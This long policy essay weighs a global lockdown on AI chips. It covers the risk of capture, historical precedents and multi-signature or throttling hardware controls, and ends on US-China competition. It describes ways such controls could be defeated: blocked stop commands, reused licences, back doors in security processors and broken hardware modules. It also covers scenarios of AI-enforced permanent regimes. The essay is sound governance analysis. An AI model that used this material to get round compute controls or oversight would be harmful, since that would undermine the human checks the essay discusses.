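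A second decade is harder to justify than the first. Safety research probably makes its easiest discoveries early, so suppose that ten more years lower the chance of catastrophe by only five points. The chance of capture rises by about 15 points over the same period, from 18% to 33%. The extension is then worthwhile only if fewer than about a third of captures are irreversible.

Nobody knows the real yearly chance of capture, and it would not stay constant, because controlling the chips would become more tempting as AGI came closer. The calculation also leaves out neglect, which would reduce the ten-point benefit, and drift, which could harm many people without ending in tyranny. But it does show that supporters and opponents need to estimate how long the lockdown would last and whether people could undo a capture, as well as how likely a capture is.

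### Could people undo a capture?

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that totalitarian regimes either lost a war or relaxed after a change of leader, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin died. New leaders relaxed control partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better. A regime could keep its future leaders loyal by isolating them from the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Writing on Econlib in 2005, Caplan concluded that the great dangers are technologies that solve the problem of succession and any movement towards world government.

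In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead countries to unite, and that "unification itself is the greater threat", but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours considers perpetual totalitarianism much less likely than he does, and thinks more global cooperation is probably worth some risk.

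Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% is about 0.005% a year. If a lockdown lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points over a decade, it would have to raise that yearly rate about 200-fold before the harm cancelled the benefit. If it lowered the chance by only half a point, a tenfold increase would be enough. This comparison favours a lockdown only weakly, because Caplan's figure is a guess about the next thousand years in general, and a global authority over AI chips in the years before AGI could easily be far more dangerous than the average.

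The calculation above depends heavily on whether a bad regime eventually ends and leaves people able to recover. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, calls one that does "a dark age in our story". He reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for regimes that destroy almost all of humanity's potential, even if they do not last for ever.

AGI could make recovery much harder. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes four things that have brought down governments and how each could disappear:

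| Cause of instability | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany's defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government has no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese policy changed under new leaders | AI officials do not age, and new medicine might stop human leaders from ageing |
| New technology that changes people's values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant regime is too strong for any new technology to overturn |
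| Rebellion | Soldiers and police stage a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems replace the soldiers and police |

A regime with AGI could also store an exact record of its founders' goals in many places. Whenever it was unsure what to do, it could restart an unaltered copy of an AI system that held those goals and ask for a decision. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could probably last for millions of years. This conclusion is about feasibility rather than likelihood, and it assumes that developers have learned to align AI. The role of ageing is also uncertain. The paper cites one estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age.

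Most of these changes require AGI, which a lockdown would prevent. Someone who captured the authority while the lockdown was working would still depend on human soldiers and officials and would eventually die, as earlier dictators did. People could probably reverse most such captures, but even a temporary dictatorship can kill millions.

The danger is much greater if whoever captures the authority secretly resumes training. They would have the chips, and their inspectors would keep everyone else from catching up, so the lockdown would have given one group a monopoly on AGI. This risk is greatest when the authority guards enough hardware to train an AGI within months. The MIRI draft would keep that much hardware in service, whereas the hardwired pause would eventually retire it.

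### Are AI chips like uranium?

Supporters often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments control without watching everybody. One critic, who was a leading adviser to the American government on chip export controls, thinks the comparison fails. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow it from the enrichment plant to the power station, and nobody needs to watch the people who use the electricity. But AI chips are general-purpose, so the same chip can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model, depending on the program it runs.

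The critic spent months looking for a technical way to block dangerous uses while keeping other work private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Severe controls would therefore intrude on everyone who uses the chips. They would also give great power to whoever ran them, at a time when many democracies are weakening. The critic still accepts some export controls and a duty on sellers to check who their customers are.

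The strength of this objection depends on what a lockdown forbids. It is fairly weak against a cap on very large training runs, which inspectors should be able to detect without reading anyone's work. It is much stronger against a ban on AI research or limits on how people may use existing models.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the main reply. It defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and either country could eventually halt the chips remotely. The paper compares this with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require drug factories and pharmacies to register, pass inspections and keep records. Doctors and patients put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional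 shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and people don't regard the system as a dictatorship.

Few people would have to deal with the chip rules. An H100 costs far more than a phone or laptop, so no ordinary device contains one. Training a frontier model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could link together in secret. According to the essay, the rules would make chips perhaps a few percent more expensive and the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated. It also cites a January 2026 decision by the Trump administration to require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and security and to send chips for outside testing, which hardly anyone protested.

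The comparison with medicines is reassuring about the burden on ordinary people, but less so about the risk of capture. Controlling Xanax gives a government little power over its opponents, but the ability to switch off every large data centre would let it cripple a newspaper, a bank or a rival state, even if officials never looked at anybody's laptop.

### Why even an honest authority might drift

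*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that the line between AI chips and consumer hardware may not last. If production of consumer devices seemed on course to double, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s, Plan A might limit the number sold or require designs that cannot train AI. Some owners of powerful home computers object strongly to locks on what they may run. They also doubt that engineers could design consumer chips that cannot train AI, because graphics and AI use much of the same arithmetic.

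Better training methods might eventually let a single chip reproduce today's strongest models. Officials who sincerely wanted to prevent dangerous AI would then have to abandon the controls or extend them from data centres to offices and homes. Bostrom argues more generally that restricting equipment works well against some threats but fails once the ingredients are everywhere, after which he thinks only surveillance would work. A long lockdown could therefore lead to surveillance of people, even if its founders intended to monitor only chips.

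Controls can also spread beyond their original purpose because they are useful. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* gives the example of facial recognition, which police departments may introduce to find missing children and later use for mass surveillance. A switch that can turn off a chip during a dangerous training run can also turn it off when its owner does something the government finds inconvenient. A government with close ties to certain companies might use it against their competitors.

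A government could also adopt only the parts of a plan that increase its own power. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download, but would make companies publish their research so that others could build comparable systems. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* admits that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the publishing requirement. The plan would then concentrate power instead of spreading it as its designers intended.

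### The Baruch Plan

Governments have previously considered giving an international authority control over a dangerous technology. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the United Nations. A new authority would own or manage every stage of nuclear production that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. It would license and inspect all other nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place.

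The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan shows how distrust can stop an authority from being created at all. Because this one never existed, we don't know whether it would have stayed honest. Soviet leaders expected the United States and its allies to dominate it, and each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. China or the United States could raise the same objections to an authority over AI chips. Bostrom notes that both superpowers feared nuclear war for decades and could have saved more than $10 trillion by disarming, but achieved only limited reductions. After the Baruch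 Plan failed, governments eventually accepted the weaker controls of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries keep their own nuclear materials.

### How American chip controls have changed

The United States already controls who may buy AI chips, so its record is the closest available test of how a government would behave. Its policy has changed repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
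| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts exports of Nvidia's H20 |
| July 2025 | It allows them again |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to consider H200 exports case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them |
| November 2026 | The government tightens rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad |

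*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the administration quietly reversed the H20 ban after three months. The decision to allow H200 sales to China followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). The government would also receive a 25% cut of the sales. *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which China still could not buy.

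The pressure apparently continued after the rules changed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, pushed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. In November it said it had stopped the shipments, without giving a reason. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that the government moved to close the overseas route the same month, as Trump prepared to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

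Kessler defended the January change on the grounds that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Some adjustment is sensible, and the export rules were meant to limit China's access to chips rather than to prevent AGI. But the reversals show how easily a company and a president can change a policy the government had justified on national security grounds. Just over five weeks passed between Trump's announcement and the final rule. Writing a lockdown into law would make it harder to reverse, but also harder to correct if somebody captured it.

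These events are much better evidence of neglect than of capture. Nobody used the export controls to establish a dictatorship. The government weakened them when it expected commercial and diplomatic benefits. A lockdown would create far stronger commercial pressure because it would restrict sales everywhere, including in the United States.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also promise to restrain itself. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause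 training of more powerful models."

Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, after 29 months. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member argued for more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

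Opponents can fairly cite this as a promise that Anthropic weakened when keeping it became burdensome. The company could rewrite the promise without any outside body's agreement. But a law that bound every company would remove the reason Anthropic gave for changing it. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. The case therefore counts heavily against voluntary restraint but much less against legal restraint. A government that feared foreign competitors might still use Anthropic's argument to drop its own restrictions.

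### Unrestricted AI can concentrate power too

Advanced AI is so powerful that an authority over chips would be dangerous, but so would a company that builds AGI first. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that if humans keep control of AI, the race to AGI will probably end with one winning company. That company might gain a dominant share of the economy, merge its interests with those of its government, or try to overthrow that government. Ordinary people would have little influence in any of these cases. Power over computing is already concentrated in a few American companies.

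A fair comparison must also count this risk. The lockdown discussed earlier lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by ten points and has an 18% chance of capture. Suppose it also eliminates a 5% chance that someone uses AGI to seize power permanently during the same decade. Its benefit is then 15 points, and it is worthwhile if fewer than about 82% of captures are irreversible, compared with 55% before.

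That figure may make a lockdown look better than it is, because postponing AGI does not settle who will control it. If the authority eventually lets one favoured company resume training, it will have chosen the winner instead of preventing one. The extra years help only if people use them to pass laws, strengthen legislatures or spread access to the technology. Competition also protects people while it lasts. Several companies now have models of similar strength, so a customer refused by one can go to another, but a global chip authority would have no competitor.

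Supporters of a lockdown are still right that opponents cannot assume today's distribution of power would last without one. If AGI is close and there is no lockdown, somebody will control the first AGI, and voters may not have chosen them.

### Does it help to call a lockdown temporary?

A short lockdown is much safer than a long one if it ends on schedule. At a 2% yearly chance of capture, a five-year lockdown carries a risk of about 10%, while a fifty-year one carries a risk of 64%. But suppose the authority can renew the lockdown for another five years whenever a term expires, and does so four times out of five. The lockdown will then last 25 years on average if nobody captures it, and the overall chance of capture rises to about 35%.

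Governments often renew emergency powers in this way. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but successive presidents kept renewing the emergency, which was still a legal basis for sanctions more than 45 years after Carter declared it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. When both houses voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override him.

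Other emergency measures have ended, usually because someone outside the agency that used them objected. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for wartime purposes such as security and rationing, and the police kept demanding them for years after the war. A motorist who refused to show his card took the matter to court and lost, but the judges criticised the police for routinely asking for cards, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

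A lockdown would be harder to end this way. Everybody could see that the hostages were home and the war was over, but without an agreed test for safe AGI, officials could always say they needed more time. Outsiders would struggle to tell which officials meant it and which were protecting their jobs or power.

*AGI and Lock-in* explains how a series of extensions could become permanent without anyone planning it. A dominant group can first make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to learn how to last for centuries. Each step may look like a cautious response to a dangerous world.

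A time limit therefore offers real protection only if someone other than the authority can enforce it. The law could expire automatically unless a legislature votes to renew it, so officials would have to justify every extension in public. But chip companies could then end the lockdown by blocking a single vote, perhaps just as AGI became feasible. Legislators who worry most about capture should accept that risk and choose short terms, while those who worry most about AI will want longer ones. Whatever the term, a legislature can enforce the end date only if the authority cannot use the chips to overpower it.

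## Can the controls be divided so that no one party holds them?

An authority that needed someone else's permission to run the AI chips could not use them to overpower a legislature. Several writers and engineers want to divide that permission among bodies that distrust one another, and to build the division into the chips. Others would rely on laws, rival governments that check each other, or an AI system as guardian. Each design still requires people to trust someone, even if only the engineers who made the chip.

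### Chips that need several signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described such a chip in *d/acc* (2025). He would start with laws that make people pay for the harm their AI causes. If he became convinced those were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

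Such a scheme would probably use public-key cryptography, which works like this:

1. Each body generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. The factory stores the three public keys in every chip, where the owner cannot change them.
2. Every week, each body uses its private key to sign a short message, such as "AI chips may run until 14 March".
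3. The bodies publish their signatures, and owners pass them on to their chips.
4. Each chip uses the stored public keys to check that all three signatures are genuine and that the date has not passed.
5. If a signature is missing, the chip stops when the last permission runs out.

The chips need regular permission because a command to stop would be unreliable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block the command. Without the private key, however, the owner cannot forge the signature that grants permission.

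Buterin's signatures would work on either every chip or none, so the three bodies could not shut down one company and spare another, and a government could not easily exempt its own army. That rules out some of the abuses that opponents fear most, such as denying chips to a newspaper. But the bodies also could not stop AI training without cutting off hospitals' AI services, so the design suits a short emergency pause better than a ten-year lockdown.

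Aguirre's version is more selective. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, a "governor" licenses a user to do a fixed amount of training or inference, after which the user needs new permission. The governor would normally be the company that sold the chips, but the chips could instead require signatures from several governors. Governors could then stop training while leaving services running, or cut off a single user they disliked.

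Designers also have a security reason to issue individual licences. An owner might save an old licence and use it again. To prevent this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the chip generate a random number that the next licence must contain. Each chip would also have thousands of small security blocks that check the licence separately, so disabling one would achieve little. But a licence that contains one chip's random number works only on that chip, so the issuer can refuse a particular owner. Buterin's universal signature avoids this danger only if every chip has a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

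### The power to halt and the power to restart

If three bodies must all sign, any one of them can halt the world's AI chips by doing nothing. If only two of the three must sign, a single stubborn or captured body can no longer halt the chips. But two bodies can then restart them over the third's objection, even if the third has evidence that the danger has not passed.

This trade-off applies to any number of signers. If k of n bodies must sign, k bodies can run the chips and n − k + 1 can halt them. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k makes misuse harder but deadlock easier. In the table, each body has a 10% chance of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others.

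| Signatures required | Captured bodies can run the chips | Captured bodies can halt the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Dividing the controls helps a great deal if the bodies are really independent. If one government can put pressure on all of them, or if they all keep their private keys on the same faulty equipment, the risk goes back towards 10%. The best rule also depends on what a halt would do. In a short emergency, an unnecessary halt is a harmful mistake. In a long lockdown, banks and hospitals would rely on approved AI, so anyone able to halt everything could use that power to coerce others.

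Petrie and his co-authors propose a more flexible design called a flexHEG. A sealed case would hold the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The guarantee processor could produce proof of what the chip had done or enforce rules that several states had signed.

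*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would require more agreement to make a rule than to extend one. All the main powers would have to sign any new rule, which would expire after perhaps three months. If they failed to agree on the next rule, a majority could extend the existing one. No single country could then impose a rule or shut everyone down by refusing to sign.

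This arrangement also has weaknesses. If there are only three signers, two of them can refuse an extension until the third gives in. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could approve a stricter rule in public, secretly extend the old one, and keep running a hidden data centre under it. Requiring unanimity also lets the country least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are. A training limit might have to fall a hundredfold within two to four years as methods improve, and any signer could block each reduction. The signers could avoid some of these disputes by writing future reductions into the original rule.

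Deadlock would do less harm if chips fell back on a basic set of permitted uses instead of stopping. Small groups of chips could always run, and so could models that the signers had already approved. This fallback is attractive for a lockdown because a failure to agree would stop new training but leave existing services alone. However, nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the fallback rules. For example, if an approved model turned out to be dangerous, users could still run it.

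No signing rule can permanently bind a country that makes its own chips. Petrie and his co-authors acknowledge that such a country could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the guarantee processor. The tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in use don't have one either. Buterin calls his proposal a stopgap because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

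### Slowing chips down instead of stopping them

A chip could also slow down when permission is missing. In 2026 a team at Princeton University tested this in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes four controls that all restrict how quickly the chip's processors can get data from memory on the chip.

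Three of the controls act on the cache, a small, fast memory that holds data the processors are likely to need again. Cutting its capacity to one eighth made the simulated chip 80% slower at processing prompts. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the writing of answers by 80% but hardly affected the processing of prompts. The fourth control limits access to a separate memory inside each processor core. The controls mostly slowed six graphics, scientific and data-conversion programs much less than they slowed the language models, whereas switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything. Every control took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

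An 80% reduction would stretch a four-month training run to 20 months, but an owner with five times as many chips could make up for it. Buterin wants a reduction of at least 90%. The Princeton team simulated only the running of finished models. Training would probably slow down too, because it involves similar calculations to prompt processing.

Throttling would reduce the damage from a deadlock. If a missing signature left the chips at a fifth of their normal speed, hospitals could keep their most important services running, and a hostile signer could threaten less harm. But throttling would not settle who gives the order. Ma and Forzani assume that the signal comes from a trusted source and that nobody can alter the chip.

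### Could a rival hide something in the chip?

China would have good reason to suspect that a security processor designed in the United States contained a back door, a hidden function that would let the designer switch off Chinese chips or exempt American ones from the rules. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two encryption standards. A weakness in a physical seal could be even harder to find, because the science of seals is less developed than cryptography.

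Rival countries could publish the whole design and require its engineers to justify every choice. They could also design it together from the start. If they trusted each other too little for that, each side could build its own security processor, and every chip would contain both. The chip would lock itself whenever the two gave different results, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. This amounts to a two-of-two rule, since either side could halt the chips by building its processor to give different results.

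Inspectors would also need to check that the factory had followed the design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that they take perhaps one finished device in every thousand and photograph its circuits in great detail. If they always recognised an altered chip, they would have these chances of catching at least one:

| Altered chips | Chance of detection |
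|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling therefore works well against secret large-scale training, which takes thousands of chips, but poorly against model theft, which may take only one altered chip.

Owners could also break into chips that were made as specified. Aguirre is fairly optimistic about preventing this, because modern phones already use similar hardware to block unapproved software and to lock themselves when stolen, and he considers that hardware quite secure. But a government with a national laboratory would have far more resources than a phone thief. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an expert on hardware security modules, the hardened devices in which banks and others keep secret keys. The expert said that security researchers had broken the protection of every such module they had obtained.

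*Verifying International Agreements on AI* favors putting the checks in equipment outside the AI chip. Engineers could then improve the security without redesigning the chip, and chip companies would not have to sacrifice speed for it. Inspectors would still have to visit occasionally to look for signs of tampering.

### Laws, courts and a council of rivals

Automatic expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, have a mixed record. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress put an end date of 2005 on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress also put a ten-year limit on its 1994 assault weapons ban, which expired in 2004. The agencies that used the surveillance powers wanted to keep them, while gun makers and many gun owners wanted the weapons ban to end. A lockdown would have lobbies on both sides, because security agencies would value the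 controls and chip companies would want to sell more chips.

The clause also has to match the hardware. If chips need weekly signatures and the law that created the signing bodies expires, the chips will stop working once the signatures end. Legislators who meant to restore freedom would instead shut down the world's AI. Engineers could design the chips to stop needing signatures after a set date, but legislators could then never extend the lockdown for those chips, however dangerous AI had become.

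Published rules make some abuses easier to see. If every chip follows the same public code, outsiders can check that the code doesn't single out a company or a political party. A rule can still be unfair without naming anyone, for example if it slows a type of chip that only one country uses.

Courts can correct a national authority that is too lax or too strict. Aguirre wants judges to be able to halt training that endangers the public, and a company that lost its licence could ask a judge to restore it. Judges would have much less influence over a group of international bodies, which no national court can command. Courts are also slow, and a company whose permission expires every week might go bankrupt before its case was heard.

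A council of rival governments needs no judge, since each member has its own reasons to watch the others. China and the United States would each be unlikely to approve a rule that gave the other's companies a monopoly on AGI. The members might still agree to keep AGI for themselves at everyone else's expense. One remedy is to require a joint signature from the smaller countries, which would give them a veto. Each additional veto makes abuse harder but also slows decisions, which is a serious problem if AI advances within weeks.

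### An AI as guardian

Some people would rather give the controls to a machine that has no career, family or party. In a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of many robots. Its builders would give it fixed goals, including preventing dangerous technologies, not rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI.

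Such a guardian would not take bribes or grow old, and it might be easier to build safely than a superintelligence with no limits. But its builders would first need to know how to give an AI more capable than themselves the goals they intended, keep those goals stable for up to two centuries, and make sure it gave up power at the end. Supporters want a lockdown mainly to give researchers time to learn these things. The guardian would also be AGI by most definitions, so somebody would have to take the risk of building AGI before the guardian could protect the world. If the builders made a mistake, it might be impossible to correct, because the guardian would control the robots.

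An AI system could realistically take on a much more modest role sooner. It could examine a company's private records in a sealed computer and report only whether the company had broken the rules. It would have no power over anyone, and people could replace it. Each side would still need confidence that nobody had trained it to lie for the other.

### Can inspectors protect privacy?

Dividing the controls does not make them less intrusive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* largely agrees with the critic of the uranium comparison, who doubted that chips could block only dangerous computing and keep other work private. To enforce such a rule, a chip would need a program that could tell whether any possible computation was dangerous, but the danger often depends on how people use the result. Petrie and his co-authors give the example of searching a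 computer system for weaknesses, which involves the same calculation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

Researchers who work on verification reply that a treaty could limit something easier to measure, such as the size of a training run. They propose several ways to do this without reading anybody's data.

Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result, showing how much computation went into it. The next chip adds its own share. When the model is finished, the system adds up the receipts and reports only that the total is below the limit.

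In **time accounting**, an owner shows that known, permitted work filled nearly all the hours its chips were available. This is demanding for an owner of 10,000 H100s. The chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so the owner would have to account for more than 99% of their hours in a year to rule one out.

**Slow connections.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A limit of one megabyte per second would let through about 250,000 tokens of text each second, at four bytes per token. But a full update for a model with a trillion weights is about two terabytes, at two bytes per weight, and would take 23 days to send over the same connection. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

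All of these methods leave gaps. Developers may learn to train with much less communication, or compress the updates. They could also train several small models separately and combine them into one system that exceeds the limit, though it would probably perform worse than a single large model. Regulators could account for such combined systems by setting the limit lower.

So the critic is right about rules against dangerous uses but probably too pessimistic about limits on the size of training runs. Privacy would suffer more if a lockdown also covered research or the use of existing models. In those cases, Petrie and his co-authors fall back on human inspectors, who might read detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remembered.

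### What engineers have built so far

Much of the basic technology exists. Intel and IBM sell computers with features they can unlock remotely after a customer pays. Some Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data while the chip is working on it and can prove which software is running. Researchers have used this technology in a prototype that tests an AI model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

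The designs that would divide control over a lockdown are much less advanced:

| Design | Stage |
|---|---|
| Private tests of AI models | Working prototype |
| Throttling through the chip's memory | Simulation |
| Thousands of security blocks in each chip | Published design |
| Guarantee processor in a case that resists attack by a state | Concept |
| Weekly signatures from several international bodies | Concept |

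*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual", and a 2026 review by Samar Ansari, which Ma and Forzani cite, found that hardware mechanisms for enforcing rules were still largely policy proposals. Some versions could arrive sooner than others. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider entirely new chips, additions to existing hardware, and changes to software alone. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but expected most other methods to take years of research.

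Until then, they think in-person inspections could often replace the missing technology. A lockdown starting in 2027 would therefore depend at first on human inspectors and the officials who direct them. Governments could divide that power too, for instance by sending inspectors from rival countries to every site, but only the governments could enforce the arrangement.

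## Would a country that restricts itself be overtaken?

If a careful country stops developing AI while a careless one continues, the careless one builds AGI first, and the careful one loses its influence over how that happens. Companies face the same problem. A company that pauses may lose customers, researchers and investors to its competitors, and AGI still arrives at about the same time. A one-sided lockdown would then be worse than none, because the danger would remain and the least cautious developers would have the technology.

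### Who makes this argument?

The US government argued repeatedly in 2026 that a country that restricts its own AI development would be overtaken. In September, two days after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). His allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Business Standard reported the phrase as "robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*), which would extend his opposition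 to strict American laws as well.

Opponents of a pause also point to national defence. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that hackers already attack every government constantly. It calls letting others surpass a country's AI companies unilateral disarmament, because the country would lose its best means of finding and fixing weaknesses in its computers.

Several people who want slower development accept part of the objection. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too.

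Companies that restrain themselves already risk being overtaken by rivals. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that scientists have sometimes held back, as biologists did at Asilomar, but that commercial rivals rarely do. It attributes Boeing's decision to hide the limitations of its 737 Max airliner to pressure to catch up with Airbus. A national law would bind all American companies but not Chinese ones, so the risk of being overtaken depends mainly on how quickly Chinese companies could catch up.

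### How far behind is China?

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This backward-looking gap is the time since American models first matched the ability of today's best Chinese model. A government considering a pause needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present level. That gap is less certain because it is a forecast, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

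The American lead looks much smaller on some measures. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Stanford University's finding that Chinese models had almost matched American performance. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came to a similar conclusion in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at a record low of 6%, compared with 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. But a government can't work out from a 6% difference in performance how many months of work separate two models. Scores also get closer together once the best models can do most of a test.

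In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI. The author thinks release dates understate the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The analysis estimates that the gap would be about 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones closely.

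The author compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, who blocks the wind. The best-known way for a company to benefit from a leader's work is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Followers can also use methods that the leader has already tested, buy the same training data more cheaply a few months later, read published research, or steal secrets.

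The estimate starts from work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese counterparts. Judging by how ability has risen with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers close about six and a half months of that gap, as much as they would gain from having four times as many chips.

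The evidence for the second step is scarce. It comes partly from experiments DeepSeek reported when it released R1, and other estimates vary widely. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and credits changes to the model's design. The first step is uncertain too. In another post, the AI Futures Project puts the American advantage in compute at only fivefold. That figure appears to cover whole countries, whose chips serve many companies and purposes, so the 16-fold figure is probably the better guide to the leading developers. But if the true ratio were five, the same conversion would give a lead of seven or eight months, enough to explain almost all of today's gap without copying.

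### Why copying yields less as the gap closes

A follower that is far behind can learn from almost every answer a stronger model gives. As the follower's own model improves, fewer of those answers are better than what it could produce itself, and once the two models are equal, the follower can learn nothing more by imitation. The other forms of following also depend on a leader that keeps making progress, because a leader that has stopped tests no new methods and buys no new data for others to use later.

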